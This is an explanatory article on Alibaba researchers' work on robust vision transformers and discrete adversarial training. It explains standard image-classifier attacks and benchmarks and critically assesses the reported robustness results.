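# Alibaba Security's research on robust vision transformers and adversarial training

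## What did the Alibaba researchers study, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine", to a picture. Modern classifiers label ordinary photographs well, but they make many more mistakes when someone has deliberately altered the photograph, or when the picture is of a different kind from those in the training data, such as a pencil sketch given to a classifier trained on photographs. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label in these cases.

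A group of researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, has published on this subject since 2019. Its regular authors include Xiaofeng Mao, Yuefeng Chen, Xiaodan Li, Ranjie Duan, Yuan He and Hui Xue. Two of the group's papers are better known than the rest. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi et al., 2021) presents the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT), a classifier with a redesigned architecture. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen et al., 2022) introduces discrete adversarial training (DAT), a method that changes how a classifier is trained but not its architecture.

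### The group and its papers

Both papers list the Alibaba researchers under "Alibaba Group", without naming a division. Evidence linking them to the company's security division comes from a 2021 competition held alongside the computer vision conference CVPR. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) lists the organisers as the TSAIL group at Tsinghua University and "the Alibaba Security group", and its Alibaba authors include Chen, Mao, He and Xue. The call for participants, *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021), also lists Alibaba Security as an organiser and offers the top 20 teams a fast track in the division's campus recruitment. Li and Duan are linked to the division only through joint papers with these researchers. Duan was still at Swinburne University of Technology when the RVT paper came out, and had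 an Alibaba address by the time of the DAT paper.

Most of the dates below come from the *Xiaofeng Mao* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. The page also includes work by other people with the same name, in robotics and battery research.

- 2021, AAAI: *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, on combining known attacks into stronger ones.
- 2021, CVPR: *Adversarial Laser Beam*, on fooling image models in the physical world by shining a laser at the object.
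- 2022, CVPR: *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, which the authors had first posted in May 2021.
- 2022, NeurIPS: the paper on discrete adversarial training.
- 2023, CVPR: *ImageNet-E*, a test set of photographs with edited attributes. dblp gives Li as first author, and Mao is not on the paper.
- 2023, ICCV: *COCO-O*, a test set for programs that locate objects in pictures.
- 2024, *International Journal of Computer Vision*: *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, on adapting a pretrained model to a new task without losing its robustness.
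- 2025, same journal: *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, for which dblp lists Chang Liu as first author and Chen, He and Xue among the others.

Members of the group have since turned to language models. Mao, Chen and Xue co-wrote *S-Eval* (2025), a safety test for such models. Chen, Xue and Duan co-wrote *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses S-Eval's 28 risk categories in a model that screens what chatbots receive and write. Duan and Xue also co-wrote *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), on the safety of AI agents.

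### What a vision transformer is

Until about 2020 most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which build up their representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Patches are commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 of them. The model adds a position embedding to each vector, a second vector that encodes where the patch was in the image, because the later steps would otherwise ignore the order of the patches. In the attention step, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every patch's vector, compares each query with all the keys, and gives each patch a weighted mixture of all the values, with more weight where query and key match well. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries,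 keys and values, d is the length of a query, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Several such comparisons, known as heads, run in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each patch's vector separately. The model repeats these two steps in a stack of blocks, often twelve. The original design also includes a classification token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. This token passes through all the blocks and gathers information from the patches through attention, and the model derives the label from its final state.

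### Attacks and the perturbation budget

Researchers distinguish two kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness is how well a model handles inputs that an opponent has changed to cause a mistake. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to see. Robustness to distribution shift is how well a model handles test images that differ in kind from its training images, with no opponent involved.

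For the first kind, the opponent's changes must be limited, since anyone can make a classifier fail by painting over the picture. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Image files store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps, about 3 percent of the range.

Let x be the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes an adversarial example x′ in one step:

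x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y, θ))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every value by the full ε, which approximately maximizes the loss within that limit. If gᵢ is the gradient at value i and δᵢ is the change made there, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. With each δᵢ confined between −ε and ε, that sum is largest when every δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a wrong label.

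The approximation holds only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y, θ)))

Here Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack uses random trial and error instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

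Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The figure means little without the attack used and ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel. A larger ε can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. At 128/255, the attacker can turn any image a uniform grey. An attack can also miss adversarial examples that exist, so each measured score is an upper limit on the true one.

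How much the choice of attack matters depends on the model. *Dong and colleagues'* subject, the 2021 competition, gives some idea.

 

More than 1,600 teams entered the contest's main track, where they wrote attacks on 30 defence models, 15 of which were kept secret until the second stage. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Dong and colleagues scored each attack by the share of images that the models got wrong, and allowed fewer than 100 gradient calculations per image. The six best attacks scored between 50.887 and 51.104 percent. The third-placed team explained that the scores were so close because about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40 percent almost never could be attacked successfully, so the ranking depended on the remaining tenth, which took many steps.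 *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) shows a similarly narrow spread for one large CIFAR-10 network, with an accuracy of 66.75 percent under PGD and 65.88 percent under AutoAttack.

But those models had all been through adversarial training, and the organisers chose them partly because their gradients are usable. For other models, the gap can account for most of the score. Dong and colleagues recount that stronger or adaptive attacks soon defeated most of the other defences researchers had proposed. Even in the competition, the second-placed team found that the standard loss often saturates, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing and the attack stalls even though adversarial examples exist. A one-step FGSM score on a model without adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of security, and both of the group's main papers report FGSM scores.

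The competition's second track had no pixel budget ε. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, argue that real attackers can make visible changes as long as people can still recognise the picture. In the final, five annotators judged whether each altered image still showed the same thing, and five rated its quality. The team that came second had fooled the models on only 46.08 percent of images in the first stage, the lowest rate among the eventual top five, but its images looked better than most. A pixel budget is easy to compute and compare, but it only roughly approximates what a person would notice.

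### Adversarial training and its cost

The most established defence is to train the model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Formally, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

where E is the average over the training images and their labels, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, here the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is the defender's: adjust the model so that even the worst case does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD, or one of FGSM, stand in for it. With ten PGD steps, each update of the model needs about eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one.

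Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network that scores 65.88 percent under AutoAttack has a clean accuracy of 91.10 percent, while wide residual networks, the family it belongs to, reach about 96 percent with ordinary training, so its error rate on unaltered images is roughly double. Mao and colleagues attribute the loss to over-smoothed boundaries between classes, which leave larger regions where the model is undecided, and they say the loss limits the usefulness of adversarial training in industry. DAT is their attempt to avoid it.

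### Test sets for distribution shift

For distribution shift there is no attack to run. Researchers train a model on ImageNet and then test it on collections that depict ImageNet's classes in other ways. The Alibaba papers rely on six:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, among them noise, blur, fog and image compression, each at five strengths.
- ImageNet-A contains natural, unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
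- ImageNet-R collects cartoons, graphics, video game renditions and other artistic versions.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches.
- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, and so the mildest shift of the six.
- Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, which destroys texture and keeps shape.

Five of them use plain accuracy. ImageNet-C has its own measure, the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, let E(s, c) be the model's error rate at strength s, and A(s, c) AlexNet's. Then

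CE(c) = 100 × [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and 100 means as bad as AlexNet. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two corruptions, that AlexNet averages 90 percent errors on noise and 80 percent on blur, and a new model 63 and 40 percent. Its corruption errors are 70 and 50, and its mCE is 60. The division keeps corruptions that are hard for every model from dominating the average. It also means that an mCE of 60 is not a 60 percent error rate: the invented model gets 51.5 percent of the corrupted images wrong.

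The DAT paper's figures for models without the group's improvements show that the measures can rank models differently. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized vision transformer. All rows except the last give accuracy in percent.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.13 | 72.00 |
| ImageNet under FGSM | 12.19 | 23.30 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 6.44 |
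| ImageNet-V2 | 63.20 | 57.34 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 25.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 15.56 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.38 | 5.82 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 76.70 | 77.61 |

The transformer keeps nearly twice as much accuracy as ResNet-50 under FGSM but does worse on sketches and artistic renditions. Some of that deficit comes from its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the gap is more than ten points on ImageNet-R, compared with four on clean images. ResNet-50's zero on ImageNet-A is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general, since the dataset's makers picked the pictures to defeat that model. Mao and colleagues report in the RVT paper that scores on their robustness benchmarks rise and fall together in most cases. This pair of models is an exception, which is a reason to read the attack scores and the shift scores separately.

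## Which parts of a vision transformer make it more or less robust?

The work on RVT began when Mao and colleagues attacked the vision transformers of 2021 with FGSM and found that some newer designs did much worse than older ones. PVT-Small and DeiT-S both label 79.9 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but under FGSM DeiT-S drops to 40.7 percent and PVT-Small to 26.6 percent. To find out which design changes made the models less robust, the researchers changed one part at a time in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters, then trained each version on ImageNet and tested it.

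### One change at a time

The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under two attacks with a budget of 1/255, the mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better), and accuracy on ImageNet-R. The last row shows the model that combines the useful changes.

| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 | 32.6 |
| No position embedding | 68.3 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.3 |
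| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 33.6 |
| Tokens-to-token patch embedding | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 69.6 | 36.7 |
| Last two blocks on a coarser grid | 74.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 66.9 | 35.5 |
| The same, plus four early blocks on finer grids | 76.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 71.6 | 36.8 |
| Eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 67.7 | 34.2 |
| Local attention | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 | 28.7 |
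| Convolutional feed-forward network | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 | 39.0 |
| No classification token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 70.0 | 32.5 |
| RVT-Ti | 78.4 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 58.2 | 43.7 |

Removing the position embedding lowers accuracy on every test. On ImageNet-Sketch, where the images show little besides shape, accuracy falls from 20.3 to 12.0 percent. The kind of position embedding hardly matters. Mao and colleagues compared four kinds, and accuracy under FGSM stayed between 21.5 and 22.3 percent.

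The patch embedding turns each patch into a vector. DeiT uses a single linear map, which captures edges and corners poorly. A short stack of convolutions, known as a convolutional stem, does slightly better. A tokens-to-token embedding, which first uses attention to relate neighbouring pixels, does better still on most tests.

DeiT keeps a 14 by 14 grid of positions through all twelve blocks. Many later designs start with a finer grid and shrink it in stages, as convolutional networks do. Moving the last two blocks to a 7 by 7 grid improved every score. Adding early blocks with 56 by 56 and 28 by 28 grids raised clean accuracy to 76.4 percent but cut FGSM accuracy to 17.5 percent. PVT uses a similar layout, which may explain its weakness.

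The researchers varied the number of attention heads from 1 to 12 while keeping the model's total width constant, so more heads meant narrower ones. Accuracy under the FGSM attack rose from 17.6 percent with one head to 25.2 percent with eight, then fell to 24.7 percent with twelve.

Local attention, the main idea of the popular Swin transformer, lets patches exchange information only within small windows. This saves a lot of computation on large images. Using local attention in DeiT-Ti lowered clean accuracy by three points and accuracy under FGSM by a little over one point.

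The largest gain came from a convolutional feed-forward network, which also mixes in neighbouring patches. This raised FGSM accuracy from 22.3 to 31.9 percent. Removing the classification token and deriving the label from the average of all the patch vectors raised it to 28.4 percent. Mao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the model less dependent on where the object is in the picture.

The PGD results don't support all of these conclusions. The tokens-to-token embedding raised accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, but cut it from 6.2 to 4.7 percent under PGD, which used five steps. Local attention had the opposite effect, lowering FGSM accuracy but raising PGD accuracy to 9.0 percent. Mao and colleagues classify local attention as harmful, and its scores on corrupted and shifted images support this, but its effect under attack is unclear.

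They also report a single figure for each version. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) repeats its training runs three times, and scores on some test sets vary by about 0.6 points between runs. The convolutional stem's gain of 0.9 points under FGSM could therefore be partly chance, but the gains from the last two changes are far too large to be explained that way.

### The combined model

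RVT has a convolutional stem, a coarser last stage, a suitable number of attention heads, convolutional feed-forward networks and no classification token. Mao and colleagues did not use the tokens-to-token embedding because the computation it needs grows with the square of the image size. The smallest model, RVT-Ti, needs about as much computation as DeiT-Ti but has more parameters, at 8.6 million.

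According to the paper, the effects of the changes are "superimposed". This is roughly true of clean accuracy and ImageNet-R, where the combined model, RVT-Ti, comes within 1.5 points of the sum of the separate gains, but not of accuracy under attack. Adding up the separate gains would give about 44 percent under FGSM and 22 percent under PGD, while RVT-Ti reaches 34.8 and 11.7 percent. Its PGD score is slightly below the 12.7 percent that the convolutional feed-forward network achieves alone.

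### Attention scaling and patch-wise augmentation

Mao and colleagues then added two techniques of their own, and they mark models that use both with an asterisk. Position-aware attention scaling changes the attention formula from softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V to

Softmax(QKᵀ ⊙ (W_p/√d))V

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. W_p is a matrix with one learned multiplier for each pair of positions, so 196 patches require 38,416 multipliers. These depend only on position, not on the image, so W_p also replaces the position embedding.

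If one patch's query has scaled scores of 2, 1.5 and −1 with three keys, the softmax turns them into attention weights of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. Learned multipliers of 1, 0.2 and 1 would change the scores to 2, 0.3 and −1, and the weights to about 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. The second patch loses more than half its influence, whatever the image shows there. This is meant to reduce what an attacker gains by inflating the score of an irrelevant patch.

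Mao and colleagues' description of W_p as a soft attention mask is only partly right, because a small multiplier pulls negative scores up towards zero as well as positive scores down. If the third multiplier in the example were also 0.2, the third score would go from −1 to −0.2 and its weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.09. Even a multiplier of zero leaves a score of zero, to which the softmax still gives some weight, whereas a true mask would set the score to minus infinity. Mao and colleagues print attention maps for one patch under attack to show that scaling filters out noise. The maps illustrate the claim but can't establish how often it holds.

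Ordinary augmentation transforms a whole training image at once, for example by flipping it. Patch-wise augmentation then transforms each patch independently. It applies each of three changes with a probability of 10 percent: a slight crop followed by resizing, a horizontal flip, and faint random noise. Neighbouring patches then no longer fit together perfectly, so the model has to learn relations between patches that hold despite these changes.

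Nearly all of RVT-Ti's gain in FGSM accuracy comes from the augmentation. Attention scaling in most of the blocks raises accuracy from 34.8 to 35.3 percent, and adding augmentation raises it to 41.7. (The paper's main results table gives 42.7 for the same model, so one figure is presumably a misprint.) The choice of transformation makes little difference. Flips alone give 41.3 percent and noise alone 42.0, which supports the authors' view that the benefit comes from treating the patches differently from one another.

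The benefit shrinks quickly as models get larger. In RVT-S, which has 22 million parameters, the two techniques together add only 0.5 points under FGSM, from 51.3 to 51.8 percent, and 2 points under PGD. In DeiT, ConViT and PiT, they add 6.0 to 7.6 points of FGSM accuracy to the tiny versions but only 1.2 to 1.6 points to the small versions. The paper's statement that augmentation adds more than 5 points across different models holds only for the tiny ones.

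### Comparison with other models

The finished models did well against their contemporaries. All columns except mCE give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 79.0 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 65.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 42.2 | 29.4 | 54.6 |
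| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.7 | 7.3 | 21.6 | 41.3 | 29.1 | 62.0 |
| RVT-S* | 81.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 25.7 | 47.7 | 34.7 | 49.4 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 54.4 |
| RVT-B* | 82.7 | 53.0 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 46.8 |

RVT-S* beats DeiT-S, Swin-T and both versions of ResNet-50 on every test, at a similar size. Among the larger models, Swin-B has the highest clean accuracy and leads on ImageNet-A by more than seven points, while RVT-B* does best on the other tests.

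The two ResNet-50 rows share an architecture, but one has triple the FGSM score of the other. Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Training is the likely cause, because Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, also reach 79.0 percent when they train ResNet-50 with DeiT's recipe. Differences between models in such tables may therefore reflect training as well as architecture. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review of how transformers fail, makes the related criticism that early claims that transformers are more robust often compared large, heavily pretrained ones with smaller convolutional networks.

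This objection mostly doesn't apply to RVT's lead over DeiT, since Mao and colleagues used DeiT's training settings and no extra data. Vision transformers also keep some advantage over convolutional networks when both are trained the same way. Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and an improved ResNet-50 with the same recipe, and the transformer had the lower mCE, 56.2 against 61.6. But the advantage isn't inherent in attention. The redesigned convolutional networks in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. One of them scores 46.0 percent on ImageNet-R and 32.6 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 41.9 and 29.1 percent for DeiT-S. DeiT-S is still ahead on ImageNet-A at the usual image size.

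### How strong were the attacks?

The attack scores are the weakest part of the evidence for RVT. Perturbations were limited to 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit on ImageNet, and PGD took only five steps. None of the models was adversarially trained, and the paper has no AutoAttack results. Even this weak PGD attack reduced RVT-S*'s accuracy from 81.9 to 28.2 percent. The comparison with DeiT-S therefore shows only that RVT's design makes a weak attack less effective.

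A stronger attack might also change which parts look useful. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports results for ordinarily trained models at an attack budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of 1/255. ViT-B/16 scores 48.9 percent under PGD and 39.8 under AutoAttack. A version that takes its input from a convolutional ResNet scores 45.5 and 27.7, so the convolutional part appears to lower the score by about three points under PGD and twelve under AutoAttack. A tokens-to-token model scores 18.3 points below ViT-S/16 under PGD and 35.2 below it under AutoAttack. These models differ from DeiT-Ti in more than one part, but the result is the opposite of what the FGSM column suggests about patch embeddings. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) uses AutoAttack to avoid overestimating robustness.

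Comparisons after adversarial training are more informative, because those models keep substantial accuracy under strong attacks. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested such models with two of AutoAttack's components, limiting the change to any pixel to 4/255. DeiT-S scored 35.6 percent and ResNet-50 36.7, so attention by itself brought no advantage. XCiT-S, a transformer with some convolutions, scored 41.7. The best was ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network without attention, with 46.2. The order changed under a kind of attack not used in training, which limits the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel. DeiT-S scored 40.1 percent under this attack, ConvNeXt-T 30.6 and ResNet-50 15.6.

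A convolutional stem, one of RVT's components, helps in adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that it raised ViT-S's accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 4/255 from 44.0 to 48.1 percent, and its clean accuracy from 69.2 to 72.5 percent. This is much stronger support for the stem than the 0.9-point gain in the RVT paper. The training recipe mattered more. Without the stem, ViT-S's accuracy under attack rose from 31.8 percent with basic training to 44.0 percent when Singh and colleagues started from a well-trained ordinary model, used heavy augmentation and trained for longer.

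The claim that local attention makes transformers less robust holds up less well. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack. In February 2025, its 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models at 4/255 included Swin-L and Swin-B, which both use local attention (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026). The Alibaba group's own *EasyRobust* (2025) also reports that adversarially trained transformers do better than convolutional networks under AutoAttack, so it remains unsettled which of the two families is more robust.

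### Who has used RVT?

Two prominent papers from 2022 use RVT only as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA and the National University of Singapore, propose Fully Attentional Networks (FAN), which apply attention to the features within each vector as well as to the patches. Their FAN-B-Hybrid has an mCE of 45.2 with 50 million parameters, against 46.8 for RVT-B* with 92 million. They list RVT-S* at 51.4, two points worse than the RVT paper does. Their experiments on corrupted images agree with two of the RVT findings, that more attention heads improve robustness and that Swin's windows reduce it.

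*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, includes RVT in a robustness table. RVT-S* beats ConvNeXt-T on all the corrupted and shifted test sets, with a mean corruption error of 49.4 against 53.2 (lower is better). At the larger size, ConvNeXt-B ties with RVT-B* on ImageNet-C and beats it on ImageNet-A (36.7 to 28.5 percent accuracy), ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, though it has no component meant for robustness. RVT-B* does better only on a second set of artificial corruptions.

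Other researchers have built directly on RVT, most clearly Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, whose published code is based in part on the RVT repository. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, they attacked a random tenth of the patches in one image with five-step PGD, and RVT-Ti's confidence in the right answer fell from 63.8 to 3.1 percent. To reduce this sensitivity, they train a small second network to find the patches whose corruption would disturb the classifier most. They replace those patches with noise and train the classifier to keep its internal features steady. This lowers RVT's mCE by 1.0 to 1.3 points at all three sizes and raises the largest model's ImageNet-A accuracy from 28.5 to 32.1 percent.

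RVT's own augmentation adds random noise during training, which could inflate its ImageNet-C score because that benchmark includes noise corruptions. The same paper also reports results without the three noise corruptions, and RVT-S* still leads DeiT-S by 5.0 points of mCE, compared with 5.2 on the full set.

In their second paper, *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023), Guo, Stutz and Schiele attribute part of the problem to attention. In RVT and other transformers, nearly all patches attend to the same few patches, and noise in the image can completely change which ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that position-aware scaling reliably filters out noise. The researchers add a penalty for patches that all attend to the same places and a layer that averages over each patch's neighbourhood. Together these lower RVT-B*'s mCE from 46.8 to 44.7 and raise its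 clean accuracy by half a point.

Newer models score well above RVT on shifted images. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026), which develops a different transformer called RMT, reports 55.5 percent on ImageNet-A and 56.9 percent on ImageNet-R for its EVT-L. RVT-B* scores 28.5 and 48.7 percent. Both were trained only on the standard ImageNet, but EVT-L is probably the larger model, since "L" usually marks a larger size class than "B".

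## Can adversarial training improve ordinary accuracy instead of reducing it?

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mao and colleagues point out that it often leaves a language model's accuracy intact or even raises it. They suspect this is because text consists of discrete symbols. An adversarial sentence may contain a typo like those people make, so the model learns something useful from it, whereas the faint noise in an adversarial photograph hardly ever occurs in real photographs. Discrete adversarial training (DAT) therefore converts images into something more like text before attacking them.

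The contrast between vision and language is less clear for today's chatbots. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) compares training methods partly by how much usefulness the model loses as it becomes more robust.

### How DAT works

DAT gets its vocabulary from VQGAN, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images. VQGAN's encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, roughly one for each 8 by 8 block of pixels. VQGAN then replaces each vector with the nearest of 16,384 learned vectors, the visual words, and its decoder rebuilds the image from these words. A 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 784 visual words, and the rebuilt image looks almost the same as the original.

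If Q(x) is the rebuilt version of image x, each training step goes as follows:

1. Rebuild the image: x̂ = Q(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at x̂ and multiply it by α = 0.1: δ = α∇L(x̂, y, θ).
3. Add δ to the original image and rebuild the result: x′ = Q(x + δ).
4. Update the classifier to reduce its loss on x′.

In most places δ is too weak to change which visual word is nearest. It changes about 3.8 percent of the words, or some 30 per image. In one of the paper's examples, this alters the colour of a cat's eyes. In another, an otter looks more like a dog, so its label is arguably wrong, but Mao and colleagues believe such cases are rare.

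DAT has no perturbation budget. Limiting the perturbation δ to 4/255 lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy only from 76.52 to 76.47 percent and leaves its other scores almost unchanged.

In the second step, the attack needs the gradient with respect to the original image, but picking the nearest visual word is a jump, with no useful gradient. The usual remedy, a straight-through estimator, copies the gradient across the jump unchanged. The computation would still have to run backwards through VQGAN's encoder and decoder, which more than triples the memory and computation of ordinary adversarial training. Mao and colleagues avoid this by copying the gradient across the whole of VQGAN, reasoning that x̂ is nearly equal to x. They show examples in which the copied gradients resemble the real ones, but don't measure how close the match is.

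After training, the classifier works without VQGAN. Using VQGAN to rebuild the test images too would raise ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM from 30.66 to 55.4 percent, but it would lower clean accuracy to 74.8 percent and slow down classification. Part of the FGSM gain may be illusory, because replacing image features with the nearest codebook word can hide the gradient from an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

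### Results

Mao and colleagues added DAT to three main models. AugReg is a training recipe with heavy augmentation, and MAE pretrains a model by making it fill in hidden parts of images. All columns except mCE give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 12.19 | 76.70 | 0.0 | 36.17 | 7.38 |
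| with DAT | 76.52 | 30.66 | 74.16 | 4.38 | 41.90 | 10.80 |
| AugReg ViT-B/16 | 79.91 | 44.32 | 54.50 | 19.03 | 39.46 | 16.62 |
| with DAT | 81.46 | 51.82 | 44.65 | 30.15 | 47.34 | 23.13 |
| MAE ViT-Huge | 86.90 | 60.16 | 33.92 | 68.18 | 64.12 | 26.36 |
| with DAT | 87.02 | 63.77 | 31.40 | 68.92 | 65.61 | 32.77 |

Every score improves, but the gains in clean accuracy for ResNet-50 and ViT-Huge are only 0.39 and 0.12 points, and could be due to chance because there is only one figure per model. ViT-B/16's gain of 1.55 points is more convincing, and that model also improved on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 got worse on fog, low contrast and two kinds of blur.

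DAT raised the mean average precision (the standard score for finding and labelling objects) of the small object detector EfficientDet-Lite0 from 26.41 to 27.32 on ordinary images and from 16.11 to 17.89 on corrupted ones. In self-supervised learning, where a model pretrains without labels, DAT raised the ImageNet accuracy of three methods by 0.25 to 0.97 points.

Ordinary adversarial training does far worse on these tests. A ResNet-50 trained that way at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.53 percent and an mCE of 91.59. Even at 0.5/255, clean accuracy is 73.73 percent, below the 76.13 percent of a normally trained model. DAT takes 3.5 times as much computation as normal training, while adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 11 times as much.

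But the comparison leaves out accuracy under strong attack, which is the reason for accepting those losses. Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack only at budgets up to 1/255, the same low limit as in the RVT paper, and found that DAT helped. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of DAT-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 models to zero. They don't state the budget, so the two results may be compatible. DAT is better described as data augmentation than as a defence against a capable attacker.

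Other augmentations sometimes beat DAT. Debiased training, which mixes the shape of one picture with the texture of another, gives ResNet-50 an mCE of 67.55, far better than DAT's 74.16, and also does better on sketches and stylized images. AdvProp, which uses separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, gives ResNet-50 higher clean accuracy than DAT, at 77.59 percent. On ViT-B/16, DAT has the lowest mCE of the methods compared, but Pyramid AT, an adversarial method designed for vision transformers, has an mCE only slightly worse, at 44.95, and slightly higher clean accuracy.

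The same comparison gives another reason to distrust FGSM scores. ViT-B/16 scores 72.38 percent under FGSM when trained with AdvProp and 51.82 percent when trained with DAT, but the two versions score almost the same, 45.48 and 45.70 percent, on DamageNet, a fixed set of adversarial images made with other models.

### How much of the gain comes from the adversary?

An appendix to the DAT paper separates the effect of the adversarial changes from that of the rebuilding. The models below are all ResNet-50s and differ only in their training images.

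| Training images | Clean | FGSM | mCE | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 12.19 | 76.70 | 36.17 | 24.09 |
| Rebuilt, no attack | 76.38 | 23.94 | 76.31 | 38.41 | 24.62 |
| Rebuilt, 3.8% of words replaced at random | 76.47 | 29.01 | 74.71 | 40.19 | 26.17 |
| DAT, α = 0.1 (3.8% of words changed) | 76.52 | 30.66 | 74.16 | 41.90 | 27.27 |
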